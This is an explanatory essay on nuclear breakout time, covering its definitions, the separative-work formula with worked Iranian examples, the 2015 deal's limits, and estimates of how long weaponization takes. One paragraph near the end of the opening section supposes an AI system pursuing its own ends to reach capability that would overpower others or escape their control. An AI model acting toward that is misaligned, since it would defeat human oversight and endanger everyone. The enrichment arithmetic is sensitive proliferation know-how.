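# Breakout Time as a Measure of Warning Before a Decisive Capability

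## What breakout time means

Breakout time is an estimate of how long a state would need, after deciding to build a nuclear weapon, to produce enough weapons-grade material for one. The term comes from nuclear non-proliferation, the effort to keep more states from getting the bomb, and became widely known through the negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme that led to the 2015 agreement. Officials wanted the estimate so they could judge how long others would have to stop a government that decided to build a bomb. Sanctions, bargaining and air strikes all take time to arrange, so others could do much less with a week's warning than with a year's.

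Breakout time is only part of what determines how much warning there is, because nobody can respond to an attempt before noticing it. But it is the part that an outsider can calculate from a few facts about the state's nuclear plants, and it is hard to understand without knowing roughly what those plants do.

### The material and the rules about it

A nuclear explosive needs a core of fissile material, whose nuclei can split when a neutron of any energy hits them, releasing more neutrons that split other nuclei. In practice, this material is highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, which are forms of the same element with different weights. Only about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235 (U-235), the fissile isotope. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain the chain reaction of a bomb.

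Enrichment means raising the share of U-235 in uranium. Iran does it with gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the slightly lighter U-235 from the heavier isotope in uranium hexafluoride gas. Each centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so operators connect many of them in series. Fuel for power reactors usually contains less than 5 per cent U-235. Uranium counts as highly enriched from 20 per cent upward, and analysts call it weapons-grade at about 90 per cent. The technology is the same at every level, so a centrifuge plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material, and starting with partly enriched uranium reduces the time needed.

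Plutonium hardly occurs in nature. It forms inside a reactor when U-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons, and it stays in the spent fuel until a reprocessing plant separates it from the radioactive waste. Arguments about breakout have mostly been about centrifuges because Iran had enrichment plants but no reprocessing plant.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China). The other parties, including Iran, promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons but keep the right to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The treaty does not forbid enrichment. *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Levite and Dalton, 2026), points out that it also does not define what it means to "manufacture" a weapon. A party can withdraw on ninety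 days' notice. A state may therefore lawfully have the plant, uranium and trained staff it needs to produce enough material for a bomb, and breakout time is an estimate of how long it would take to do so once it decided to.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses checks called safeguards to verify that states keep the promise. A state declares its nuclear material and facilities, and inspectors compare the records with what they find on site. The *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) lists among their activities measuring and sampling the material, applying seals, reviewing surveillance recordings and taking environmental samples, which can reveal traces of undeclared work. The inspectors want to know whether the declaration is correct and complete, and completeness is much harder to establish.

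### How much material is enough

The amount of material used to define breakout is usually one significant quantity (SQ). The IAEA defines this as the approximate amount from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out, and sets it at 25 kilograms of U-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium. Weapons-grade uranium is not pure U-235, so its total weight is a little higher. Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the agency, puts it at about 27 kilograms in *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, a Washington Institute fact sheet from shortly before the 2015 agreement.

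The significant quantity (SQ) is less exact than it looks. It is a figure for planning inspections, and it includes an allowance for material lost in conversion and manufacture. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, rejects the common descriptions of it as the minimum for a bomb or as roughly what one bomb contains. The US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kilograms of plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. Moore says the IAEA might hesitate to do the same because halving the quantity would require its inspectors to visit about twice as often, and the agency is already short of money.

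Similarly, a uranium bomb that uses a large amount of high explosive to compress the core can need less than 25 kilograms, as Simon Henderson of the Washington Institute noted in 2021. But Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* (2015) argues that a state building its first bomb, at the risk of war, would probably want to be certain that it worked and would not skimp on material. The SQ is best taken as a convention, and a fair one for a first weapon, but a state that could manage with less would finish sooner than the published estimate.

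### Material, device, weapon

In the legal sense, "breakout" means that a state breaks out of its commitments under the NPT. Henderson distinguishes this from a technical sense, in which the state achieves a nuclear weapons capability before diplomacy or military action can stop it. Breakout in the technical sense depends on how fast the state's opponents act as well as how fast the state does, but the commonly used definition measures only the state's speed.

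In that usual, narrow definition, breakout time is the time needed to produce one significant quantity of weapons-grade material. Heinonen gives this as the commonly accepted definition. The White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, the American summary of the framework reached with Iran in April 2015, uses it, as does the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress. At the end of that time, as the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* stresses, the state has enough uranium hexafluoride for one bomb, but the material is still a gas.

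A wider definition includes the time needed to build a working device. The state's engineers have to turn the gas into metal, cast and machine the metal into a core, and surround the core with a shell of high explosive that crushes it evenly from all sides, along with a detonation system precise enough to set off the shell. The IAEA publishes estimates for part of this work, called conversion time, which is the time needed to turn a given form of nuclear material into finished metal components. It estimates seven to ten days for highly enriched uranium that is already metal, one to three weeks for pure uranium compounds of the same enrichment, and three to twelve months for uranium below 20 per cent. These figures assume that the state has built every facility it needs, tested its processes, and made and tested all the non-nuclear parts, so they are much too short for a state that has done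 none of this.

The choice between these two definitions can change the estimate greatly. In March 2022, a State Department official said that Iran would need as little as one week to produce the material for a weapon. The following month, another official said the remaining steps to a device would take about a year, according to the Congressional Research Service. Engineers can work on the explosive package while the centrifuges are still running, so the total time may be shorter than the sum of the two figures. Even so, anyone who takes "one week" to mean the time needed for a finished bomb underestimates it by most of a year.

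The widest definition ends with a deliverable weapon. For Iran, that most likely meant a warhead small and light enough for a ballistic missile. States have typically carried out several large test explosions to perfect such designs, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020). Levite and Dalton would add a military organisation able to store, protect, move and fire the weapon. Few people estimate the length of this interval, because it depends on how reliable a weapon the state wants and whether it would rely on an untested one. When officials say "breakout time" without qualification, they nearly always mean the time needed to obtain the material.

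### Latency, hedging and the threshold

Several related terms describe how close a state is to having a nuclear weapon, and writers often use them interchangeably. For example, Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, uses "nuclear latency" to mean how quickly a government could develop a weapon if it chose to, which is very close to breakout time in its wider senses. Levite and Dalton distinguish the terms by considering what the state intends.

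In their scheme, nuclear latency is unintended. A state acquires advanced nuclear capabilities useful for a weapon through peaceful or other military work, but its leaders have neither the motive nor a plan to create that option. In hedging, a state deliberately develops the capabilities it would need but chooses to go no further for now. A threshold state has taken hedging to its most advanced form. It already has what it needs to build a bomb and could have a first explosive device about three to six months after its leaders gave the order. A state that has made the fissile cores and the other components has arguably gone beyond threshold status, even if it keeps them in separate buildings, because it could assemble them in hours or days.

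Levite and Dalton compare the progression toward a nuclear weapon to climbing a mountain. On the lower path, an observer cannot tell people out for a walk from people bound for the summit. Latent capability is ambiguous in the same way. By their account, Japan has had the technology to reprocess plutonium since the 1970s and could probably build a weapon within months, yet there is little public evidence that it has any active plan to do so. A hostile state with the same plants would have the same breakout time. The Arms Control Association notes that breakout time measures capacity, not intent, and that every country has a breakout timeline of some length.

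Threshold status also depends on the time needed to produce a device, whereas breakout time covers only the material. A state can therefore be days away from the material and still fall outside the three-to-six-month band. Iran in the early 2020s is a borderline case. The State Department estimated that the remaining steps would take about a year, which put Iran outside the band. General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, told Congress in March 2023 that Iran would need "several months" to produce an actual weapon, which may have put it inside. Politicians who called Iran a threshold state tended to cite its uranium.

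### Why the material became the yardstick

Levite and Dalton list five things a state needs to reach the threshold: fissile material, the ability to build a warhead around it, a means of delivery, the military organisation to operate the weapon, and a strategy that ties these together. Analysts could in principle measure how long any of these would take, but they settled on fissile material because it is a bottleneck and because outsiders can see it relatively well and count it.

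Part of the evidence that fissile material is a bottleneck comes from the errors in indices that left it out. Sagan reviewed the indices that political scientists had built to identify states capable of making a bomb. One, by Richard Stoll, scored countries on factors such as steel, nitric acid, electricity supply, experience with research reactors, and the manufacture of cars and televisions, and it assumed that anybody could buy uranium. It listed 48 capable states in 1992 but left out North Korea, which had by then removed fuel containing plutonium from its reactor at Yongbyon. A later index, by Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke, ranked Trinidad and Tobago above North Korea for 2001, five years before the first North Korean test. It also rated South Africa short of full capability, for lack of chemical engineers and nitric acid, although South Africa had built six bombs in the 1980s and still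 held several hundred kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

These embarrassing results are a good reason to look at the material first, but they do not show that the material is sufficient on its own. Sagan himself thought the search for any single measure of latency was quixotic, and wanted researchers to study how politics and technology affect each other.

Enrichment and reprocessing need specialised plants, so they are harder to hide than the later work of making metal, shaping a core and assembling a warhead, whose progress is also harder to quantify. The IAEA's remit covers nuclear material and related activities, and no international body has a formal mandate to assess work on warheads or missiles. But even fissile material is visible largely because states agreed to let inspectors look at it, and much of that visibility is lost when inspectors lose access. The Associated Press (2026),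 in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it is under threat*, reported in November that the agency had been unable to verify Iran's stock of near-weapons-grade uranium since the bombing of June 2025.

Breakout time appealed to governments because they could calculate with it. Inspectors report kilograms, percentages and numbers of centrifuges, which an analyst can convert into weeks or months. A negotiator can then ask how much time a proposed limit on centrifuges would add, and compare proposals. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service in 2021 that the concept had been useful for quantifying American goals and structuring the talks on enrichment. Crisis Group, writing in 2015 during the talks, called it "an appealingly simple criterion" and expected Congress to judge any deal by it. Levite and Dalton understand the appeal but warn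 that such a simplified measure can produce very misleading assessments. In their view, even an exact figure for the time needed to produce one significant quantity gives only a partial idea of how long other states would have to respond.

A second question is whether anyone could measure an AI-directed actor's route to decisive physical capability in the same way. An AI-directed actor is an AI system pursuing its own ends, or a state or group that relies on AI to run its production and operations. Decisive physical capability is having enough material resources, such as weapons, robots and the industry behind them, to overpower all others or escape their control for good. The nuclear calculation starts with a decision and ends with 25 kilograms of a scarce isotope, and inspectors can observe the rate of production in between when a state lets them in. The route to decisive physical capability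 does not obviously have a counterpart to any of these.

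## How breakout time is calculated

To estimate breakout time, an analyst divides the enrichment work a state still has to do to obtain one SQ of weapons-grade uranium by the work its centrifuges can do in a year. Analysts count both in separative work units (SWU), which measure how much isotope separation a job requires. Tables often give SWU in kilograms, which is confusing because an SWU is not a weight. The number of SWU a job takes depends only on how much uranium goes in and comes out and on the share of U-235 in each stream, so it is the same whichever machines do the job.

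A plant's capacity is the number of centrifuges multiplied by the output of each. Heinonen's fact sheet for the Washington Institute puts the output of Iran's oldest model, the IR-1, at 0.75 to 1 SWU a year. Henderson's Washington Institute primer, *Iranian Nuclear Breakout*, puts two later models, the IR-2m and IR-4, at 3 to 5 SWU a year, so calculating capacity requires knowing the type of centrifuge as well as the number.

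The remaining enrichment work depends on how much enriched uranium the state already has, how enriched it is, and how much U-235 the operator is willing to leave in the waste. Some U-235 always ends up there, and recovering more of it takes more work. The analyst also has to allow time for rearranging the machines, because a plant that makes reactor fuel is not set up to make weapons-grade uranium efficiently.

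In Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?*, a former coordinator at the US National Nuclear Security Administration likens the main inputs to sliders. Having more material, higher enrichment or more centrifuges shortens breakout time, so a negotiator who wants to hold it steady can let one input rise if another falls.

### The formula

An enrichment plant splits one stream of uranium into two. MIT's *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001), a handout for a course on nuclear economics, calls them the feed, the product and the tails, which are the waste. No uranium disappears along the way, and neither does any U-235, which gives two equations:

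F = P + T

F · xF = P · xP + T · xT

F, P and T are the masses of uranium in the feed, product and tails. xF, xP and xT are the shares of U-235 in each, written as fractions, so that 90 per cent is 0.9. Combining the equations gives the feed needed for a chosen amount of product:

F = P · (xP − xT) / (xF − xT)

The separative work then follows from a function V(x), which Energy Education's *Separative work unit* calls the value function:

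SWU = P · V(xP) + T · V(xT) − F · V(xF)

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x))

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm. V(x) is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture gets purer in either direction. The formula adds the values of the two streams leaving the plant and subtracts the value of the stream entering it. Waste with very little U-235 also has a high value, so producing it takes work.

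### A worked example

The 25 kilograms of U-235 in one SQ correspond to 27.8 kilograms of uranium at 90 per cent. Suppose that a state starts from natural uranium, with 0.711 per cent U-235, and leaves 0.3 per cent in the waste. It needs 27.8 × (0.9 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003), or about 6,067 kilograms of feed, of which 6,039 kilograms become waste. The values are 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the waste and 4.869 for the feed, so the work is

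27.8 × 1.758 + 6,039 × 5.771 − 6,067 × 4.869 ≈ 5,360 SWU.

A plant with a capacity of 4,500 SWU a year would need about 14 months.

Now suppose the state already has uranium enriched to 60 per cent and accepts waste enriched to 20 per cent. The same formulas give 49 kilograms of feed and about 62 SWU, and the same plant would finish in five days.

These ideal figures leave out the time to set up the machines and any material lost along the way, and they assume that the plant runs perfectly throughout. They also assume that its capacity is fixed, which would not be true of production that grows by doubling.

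The table applies the formula to some starting points in between. Every row ends with 27.8 kilograms at 90 per cent.

| Starting material | U-235 left in waste | Feed needed | Work | Time at 4,500 SWU a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 0.3% | 6,070 kg | 5,360 SWU | 14 months |
| 3.67% | 0.3% | 740 kg | 1,920 SWU | 5 months |
| 19.75% | 0.3% | 128 kg | 520 SWU | 6 weeks |
| 60% | 0.3% | 42 kg | 126 SWU | 10 days |
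| 60% | 20% | 49 kg | 62 SWU | 5 days |

Enriching natural uranium to 20 per cent takes about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach 90 per cent, as the Arms Control Association points out. This is because enrichment consists mostly of removing U-238, and nearly all of the U-238 is removed early. A thousand atoms of natural uranium include about seven of U-235. If none of the seven were lost, reaching 3.67 per cent would mean removing some 800 U-238 atoms. By 20 per cent only about 36 atoms remain in total, and reaching 90 per cent means removing 28 more.

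The waste setting matters less, but an operator can use it to save time by using more uranium. Henderson's primer includes figures from a spreadsheet by the physicist Richard Garwin, who found that making a kilogram of weapons-grade product from natural uranium takes 170 SWU if the waste contains 0.4 per cent uranium-235. At 0.3 per cent, the formula gives 193. The faster setting saves about an eighth of the work but uses about a third more uranium, which matters little to a state with plenty of natural uranium. The last two rows of the table show a similar trade-off at 60 per cent, where seven more kilograms of feed halve the time.

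### Stock against machines

Doubling the number of centrifuges halves breakout time. Starting with uranium enriched to 60 per cent instead of natural uranium, as in the worked example, divides it by 86. To achieve the same reduction by adding centrifuges alone, a state that began with 5,060 IR-1s would have to install more than 430,000 of them. So an estimate based on the number of centrifuges can be badly wrong if it ignores the enriched uranium they have already produced.

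The machines still matter, because they produced the stock. *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2015) quotes Frank von Hippel and Alex Glaser of Princeton, who describe low-enriched uranium as "stored enrichment work". A state can do that work over several years, under inspection and for a declared civilian purpose, and still benefit from it when it decides to build a bomb. Breakout time counts only the work that remains after that decision.

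When the stock is large and highly enriched, breakout time depends mostly on factors the formula does not cover, such as the time needed to rearrange the centrifuges. Suppose that takes two weeks. It would add about 3 per cent to a 14-month estimate, which an analyst could reasonably ignore, but it would lengthen a five-day estimate to nineteen days.

### What the 2015 deal limited

According to Defense One, the American negotiators had instructions to secure a one-year breakout time that would last at least ten years. The resulting limits are in *Annex I*, the nuclear part of the agreement, published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS). For ten years, Iran could enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 centrifuges, all of them IR-1s. For fifteen years, it could not enrich uranium above 3.67 per cent or hold more than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride enriched to that level.

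Iran had far more than this when it signed. *Uranium*, a chapter in the Harvard Belfer Center's guide to the deal, lists nearly 18,500 installed IR-1 centrifuges, another 1,000 of the more powerful IR-2s, and about 7.6 tonnes of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride.

The next table applies the limits one at a time to show what each contributed. It assumes that an IR-1 does 0.89 SWU a year, so 5,060 of them have the same capacity as the 4,500-SWU plant in the worked example. It leaves out the IR-2s, which would have shortened the times in the first row.

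| | Ample stock at 3.67% | 300 kg of hexafluoride at 3.67% |
|---|---|---|
| 18,500 IR-1s | 6 weeks | 3 months |
| 5,060 IR-1s | 5 months | 12 months |

Neither the stockpile limit nor the centrifuge limit brings breakout time close to a year on its own. With ample stock, Iran could have skipped enriching natural uranium to about 4 per cent, which Brookings' *Based on breakout timelines, the world is better off* estimates is 60 to 70 per cent of the work. The permitted 300 kilograms of gas contain only about 203 kilograms of uranium, enough for a little over a quarter of a bomb. Iran would have had to make the rest from natural uranium, which is slow with 5,060 centrifuges.

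The limit on enrichment level does not appear in the table, but the other two limits depended on it. If the deal had allowed 300 kilograms of gas at 19.75 per cent, that stock would have held more than enough uranium for a bomb, and the same 5,060 machines could have enriched it to weapons grade in about six weeks.

Other provisions kept these quantities from rising again. Iran had to put its surplus centrifuges into storage under IAEA monitoring and could take out IR-1s only to replace broken ones. It could resume making IR-1s only if the spares fell to 500 or fewer. It had to dilute any enriched uranium above the 300 kilograms or sell it abroad. It could not enrich uranium at Fordow, its underground plant, for fifteen years.

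The limits on centrifuges were due to loosen after ten years, when Iran could start installing more powerful models, while the limits on its uranium stockpile and enrichment level would last another five. The Belfer guide gives differing estimates of the resulting breakout time. Some contributors expected two to three months by year fifteen, about the same as before the deal, while others thought it could be a few weeks if Iran perfected its most advanced centrifuges.

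FPRI, writing while the talks were still going on, thought it a mistake to rely on a limit on stock. Iran must keep giving up uranium it has already made to stay within such a limit, whereas it can stay within a limit on centrifuges by installing no more. It could stop giving up uranium and blame a fault in the conversion plant or a delayed shipment. By the formula, a 4,500-SWU plant makes about 120 kilograms of hexafluoride at 3.67 per cent in a month, so doubling the permitted 300 kilograms would take two and a half months and shorten the breakout time by the same amount. This is a real weakness, but it develops gradually, and inspectors who weigh the stock regularly should notice it well before the breakout time falls from a year to six months.

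### Why the estimates differed

According to FPRI, the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, calculated that Iran's breakout time would be one year with 6,000 IR-1 centrifuges and 500 kilograms of low-enriched uranium. Heinonen assumed 6,500 IR-1s and the same amount of uranium, and got seven to eight months. Since officials were promising at least a year, he wanted to know what parameters the US government had used.

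The extra 500 machines explain little of the gap, but much of it could come from the output per machine. Heinonen assumed each IR-1 produced 1 SWU a year, the performance of the latest version, although by his own account the installed machines had averaged between 0.75 and 1. He calculated that 6,500 machines fed with natural uranium would need nine months. At 0.75 SWU each, the same calculation gives a year.

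The Belfer guide explains the official estimate in a similar way. The estimate was based on the IR-1's observed performance, which was several times below its theoretical capacity, and on the existing arrangement of the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, which was not the best for making highly enriched uranium. Some experts outside government thought Iran could improve on both, exceed the stock limit, and reinstall stored centrifuges, so they estimated a breakout time at least a few months shorter.

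Reinstalling centrifuges could shorten breakout time considerably. According to FPRI, the Institute for Science and International Security could not identify even a hypothetical way of disabling centrifuges that would take more than six months to reverse. In the table's 12-month case, if Iran ran its 5,060 permitted machines for six months while engineers restored the rest, all 18,500 IR-1s would then finish the remaining work in about seven weeks, for a total of less than eight months. This calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that all the restored machines return to service at the same time and work properly. But a one-year estimate is optimistic in assuming that none of them return.

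Analysts also disagree about how much uranium a bomb needs. *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* (Lincy and Milhollin, 2025) assumes 20 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium in gas form for each weapon, of which 16 end up in the finished core. The 20-kilogram figure is 28 per cent less than the 27.8 kilograms in the worked example and would shorten the 14-month estimate by four months.

Newer centrifuges made the estimates less certain. IAEA reports had documented the IR-1's output for more than a decade, and the United States reportedly had a set of IR-1s for testing. The advanced models had no such public record. The Arms Control Association could narrow the estimates for June 2020 only to a range of three to six months, partly for that reason and partly because Iran's stock was a mixture of enrichment levels.

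By 2025, the same kinds of disagreement had much less effect on the result. Lincy and Milhollin calculated that Iran's two main enrichment sites could together do about 130 SWU a day, more than ten times the capacity of the plant in the worked example. They assumed that the waste would contain 1 per cent U-235, and treated the "up to" 60 per cent stock as 54 per cent because the IAEA's wording allows for some of it being lower. On those assumptions, a full SQ would take about 133 SWU, compared with 62 in the worked example, but at 130 SWU a day the difference adds only about half a day. They estimated that Iran would need about one week to produce five weapons' worth, and described this as a theoretical minimum that Iran would probably not achieve.

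Iran could not have been sure of the answer either. The Belfer guide notes that Iran had never practised making weapons-grade uranium and could have run into unexpected technical problems. Henderson adds that foreign sabotage had repeatedly disrupted its enrichment programme. The ideal figures are best read as the shortest time a given set of inputs allows.

### When nobody can check the inputs

An estimate also requires someone to count the centrifuges and weigh the enriched uranium. The IAEA could do much of this until June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent when the attack began (Murphy, 2026, *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*). If all of it was at 60 per cent, it contained about 265 kilograms of U-235, or ten SQs. The strikes destroyed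 or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating.

Inspectors have been unable to verify the stock since then. As of November, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), Iran had not let them return to any of the bombed facilities or enter another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which it had declared in 2025.

An analyst can still calculate the work required, because the formula needs only the enrichment levels and the amount of product, but has no reliable estimate of capacity to divide it by. If Iran can reach the 60 per cent material and has a working plant with a tenth of the capacity in the worked example, it could produce one SQ in about seven weeks. If it has no working plant, breakout time depends on how long it would take to build one.

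## Where the interval begins and ends

The formula gives the length of an enrichment job, but analysts still have to choose when the job begins and what counts as finishing it. By the usual definition, breakout time starts when a government decides to build a bomb. The calculation starts later, when the centrifuges begin making weapons-grade uranium. *How Close Is Iran to the Bomb?* (Samore, 2022) defines breakout time from this later point. If a government decided in January, spent the spring on parts of the bomb that contain no uranium, and began enriching in June, its calculated breakout time would start five months after the decision.

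Even people inside the government may find the decision hard to date. Levite and Dalton point out that nuclear work can run ahead of any formal decision, and that leaders may decide tacitly to avoid an early backlash. Sagan borrows Itty Abraham's idea of "nuclear ambivalence", in which leaders are undecided or conflicted about what they want from the programme. Even flawless intelligence work could fail to find a decision in such a government. Counting from the start of production avoids this problem, because inspectors can detect enrichment, but it leaves out everything the state did beforehand.

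### Dash, sneak-out and slow accumulation

Samore, who coordinated White House policy on weapons of mass destruction in President Obama's first term, describes three ways for Iran to get weapons-grade uranium. It could produce the uranium quickly at its declared plants (a dash), produce it at secret plants (a "sneak out"), or build up its declared programme a little at a time (a "creep out"). Published breakout times are estimates of how long the dash would take.

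In a dash, the state enriches as fast as it can and hopes to finish before anyone stops it. Analysts usually assume that it uses all its declared centrifuges and enriched uranium without interruption. FPRI objected in 2015 that Iran's opponents would probably bomb Natanz, so a dash could succeed only at the smaller plant at Fordow, deep under a mountain. FPRI cites an estimate that Fordow, with a full set of 3,000 IR-1 centrifuges, would need about a year to make a bomb's worth of material from natural uranium. On this view, Iran could not achieve a breakout time based on both plants' combined capacity while under attack. The strikes of June 2025 showed that Fordow was also vulnerable.

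A dash also leaves the state exposed after it has the material. In 2022, Samore estimated that Iran could make enough material for one bomb in a few weeks, but would need a few more months to make enough for a second and a year or two to turn the material into a warhead. For most of that time, its enemies would know what it was doing and it would have no weapon to deter them. He thought a dash made sense only if Iran believed it could ignore the threat of attack.

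The published figures don't cover sneak-out, because nobody can count a centrifuge without knowing that it exists. Iran took this route in its first weapons programme, the AMAD Plan. According to Samore, Iran's leaders approved a plan around 1999 to make five weapons by 2004, one for an underground test and four for missiles. The uranium was to come from a secret plant, now called Fordow, in tunnels near Qom. An exile group exposed other secret work in 2002, and Iran suspended most of the plan the following year. In 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed the tunnels while Iran was still building the plant.

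A state would probably take longer to sneak out than to dash. Samore expects a secret enrichment plant to take years to build. Levite and Dalton also think stealth would lengthen the effort, but doubt that anyone could work out by how much. But a state that believes nobody is watching has less reason to hurry, so it may well prefer the slower route. Crisis Group's *Missing the point on Iran's nuclear breakout time* (2015), by Ali Vaez, reports that American intelligence considered sneak-out Iran's more likely path. Lincy and Milhollin, in a 2020 version of their timetable, called work at secret sites the main nuclear risk in Iran. Samore agreed that sneak-out was safer for Iran in principle, but thought foreign spies had penetrated the programme so thoroughly that they would very likely discover a new plant before it could start.

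A precaution against one route can make another easier. Some critics of the 2015 deal wanted Iran to destroy its surplus centrifuges, which would have lengthened a dash. Richard Nephew, a former American negotiator writing for Brookings, thought this would be the worst option because Iran would have demanded factories to replace machines that broke, and their legitimate output would have helped hide any production for a secret plant. Leaving the old machines in storage under seal gave a shorter calculated breakout time but made sneak-out easier to detect.

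In slow accumulation, the state adds machines, builds up stock or raises the enrichment level at declared, inspected plants, in steps too small to provoke a strong response. By the usual calculation, no attempt has begun, since the state is not making weapons-grade uranium, but its breakout time keeps falling. According to Samore, Iran's fell from about a year under the deal to a few weeks by 2022. Analysts can track this route quite well with a series of estimates, though they can learn little about it from just one.

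Breakout time would stop being a useful measure if the state began making weapons-grade uranium openly and in small amounts. Samore thought Iran might do this under safeguards, as it had already done with uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. The stock could then grow slowly toward 25 kilograms without a dash. Breakout time would reach zero, and observers could still disagree about whether Iran was building a bomb.

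States can also combine the routes. Walsh (2014), in *A misconception that could scuttle nuclear talks with Iran*, counts North Korea as the only country to have broken out to build a bomb. Vaez lists it among the countries that sneaked out, along with Iraq, Syria, Libya and Romania, with varying success. Both descriptions are fair, because North Korea secretly removed plutonium-bearing fuel from its reactor around 1990, then announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003, three years before its first test.

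### One bomb or several

Breakout estimates usually end the interval when a state has enough material for one bomb. Walsh thinks this makes little practical sense, because a state that used the material for a test would have nothing left for a weapon. Nephew adds that a state with a single crude device is in the most precarious position, because it has given its enemies a reason to strike first and has nothing left to retaliate with.

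FPRI distinguishes "nominal" breakout time, for one bomb's worth of material, from "effective" breakout time, for enough to be reasonably certain of a usable weapon. Two bombs' worth would be enough only if a test of the first succeeded, and North Korea's early tests had gone badly. Lincy and Milhollin end the interval at five warheads, the number in Iran's original plan.

Walsh estimated that requiring two bombs would double breakout time, but the effect depends on how much enriched uranium Iran already has. Under the limits of the 2015 deal, the calculation in the previous section gives about 12 months for the first bomb. That bomb would use up the permitted 300 kilograms of enriched gas, so the second would have to start from natural uranium and would take another 14 months. By May 2025, Iran had enough 60 per cent uranium for several bombs and far more enrichment capacity. On Lincy and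 Milhollin's assumptions, enriching enough for a second bomb would have taken about one more day. The convention of counting only one bomb therefore understated Iran's task much more when breakout time was long than when it was short.

The length of the interval also depends on the kind of weapon. Outsiders often say that Japan could build one in six months to a year. Sagan cites reports of an internal Japanese government study, made after North Korea's 2006 test, in which officials estimated three to five years. They assumed that Japan would build a breeder reactor, expand its reprocessing plant and produce a prototype warhead small enough for a missile. The outsiders may have been right about a simple device, but the officials did not think a simple device would meet Japan's needs.

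### How long weaponization takes

A state that has the material still has to make a weapon from it. Estimates of how long this would take Iran range from three weeks to two years. Much of that range comes from differences in when the interval is taken to start and end, and the rest from disagreement about how much of the work Iran had already done.

The shortest estimate comes from a comparison with China's first bomb, which Chinese scientists assembled within weeks of having enough weapons-grade uranium. In *Lessons from China*, Zhang (2024) concluded that Iran could do the same in three to five weeks, possibly less. He repeated the claim in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in January 2025.

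Two days after the article appeared, David Albright and Sarah Burkhard of the Institute for Science and International Security published a rebuttal, *Response to Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article on Iran’s short timeline* (2025). They agree that much of the work on a bomb can go on before or alongside enrichment. But they argue that three to five weeks is possible only if every other part is ready when the uranium is, and they say no serious student of Iran's programme believed this was the case. China had extensive Soviet help and could develop and test its weapon without interruption, while Iran had to work under foreign surveillance and sabotage.

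Their own estimate is about six months from the decision to a crude device that Iran could test underground but not put on a missile. In their worst case, Iran works in secret for four months before it makes any weapons-grade uranium. Even then, they think Iran would need six to ten weeks or more after it had the material, at least twice as long as Zhang says.

Albright and Burkhard's argument about Iran as of early 2025 is stronger than Zhang's, because his figure depends on a level of preparation for which they knew of no evidence. But China's experience shows that the time between having the fissile material and having a weapon can be very short for a state that has prepared everything else. Anyone who adds a year to the breakout time is assuming that the state has not made those preparations.

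Other estimates are longer, mostly because they include the time to build a better weapon. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran Building Nuclear Weapons* estimates six months for a crude weapon, but two years for Iran to revive and complete the AMAD Plan and produce its first missile warhead. Vaez wrote in 2015 that Iran would need 6 to 18 months after it had the material, including the time to fit the weapon to a missile. Samore quotes an Israeli military intelligence officer who estimated in 2020 that weaponization would take up to two years, or less than one year for a test device.

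| Estimate | Counted from | Counted to | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | Material in hand | First bomb | 3 to 5 weeks, possibly less |
| Albright and Burkhard, worst case | Material in hand, after four months of secret preparation | Crude device | At least 6 to 10 weeks |
| Albright and Burkhard | Decision | Crude device | About 6 months |
| Israeli officer, quoted by Samore | Material in hand | Test device | Less than a year |
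| Crisis Group | Material in hand | Weapon on a missile | 6 to 18 months |
| Institute for Science and International Security | Revival of the AMAD Plan | First missile warhead | 2 years |

The people making the estimates also have biases. Levite and Dalton note that scientists inside a programme tend to underestimate how hard it is to bring its parts together, and may promise too much to please a ruler, as Iraqi scientists seem to have done with Saddam Hussein. Foreign experts usually come from countries that built their own bombs decades ago and had different ideas about safety and reliability.

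Sagan makes a similar criticism of a 2006 study by Robert Harney and colleagues, which used American experience to list 196 tasks in making a first uranium weapon. They estimated that a state with a prototype enrichment plant would need about four years. Sagan could not tell whether this was too short or too long, because a new nuclear state might be less competent than the United States but could also skip much of the testing that American designers consider normal.

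### Five earlier cases

Israel's nuclear programme shows how far apart the possible end points can lie. By 1968, according to Levite and Dalton, American intelligence thought Israel could assemble nuclear weapons very quickly by connecting the "last wires". According to leaked intelligence from 1970, it had enough plutonium for a weapon and components ready for quick assembly. Israel had then completed its breakout by the material definition, but still had a small amount of wiring to finish by a definition that requires a finished device. It has deliberately kept its nuclear status ambiguous ever since, so outsiders still cannot date its first bomb.

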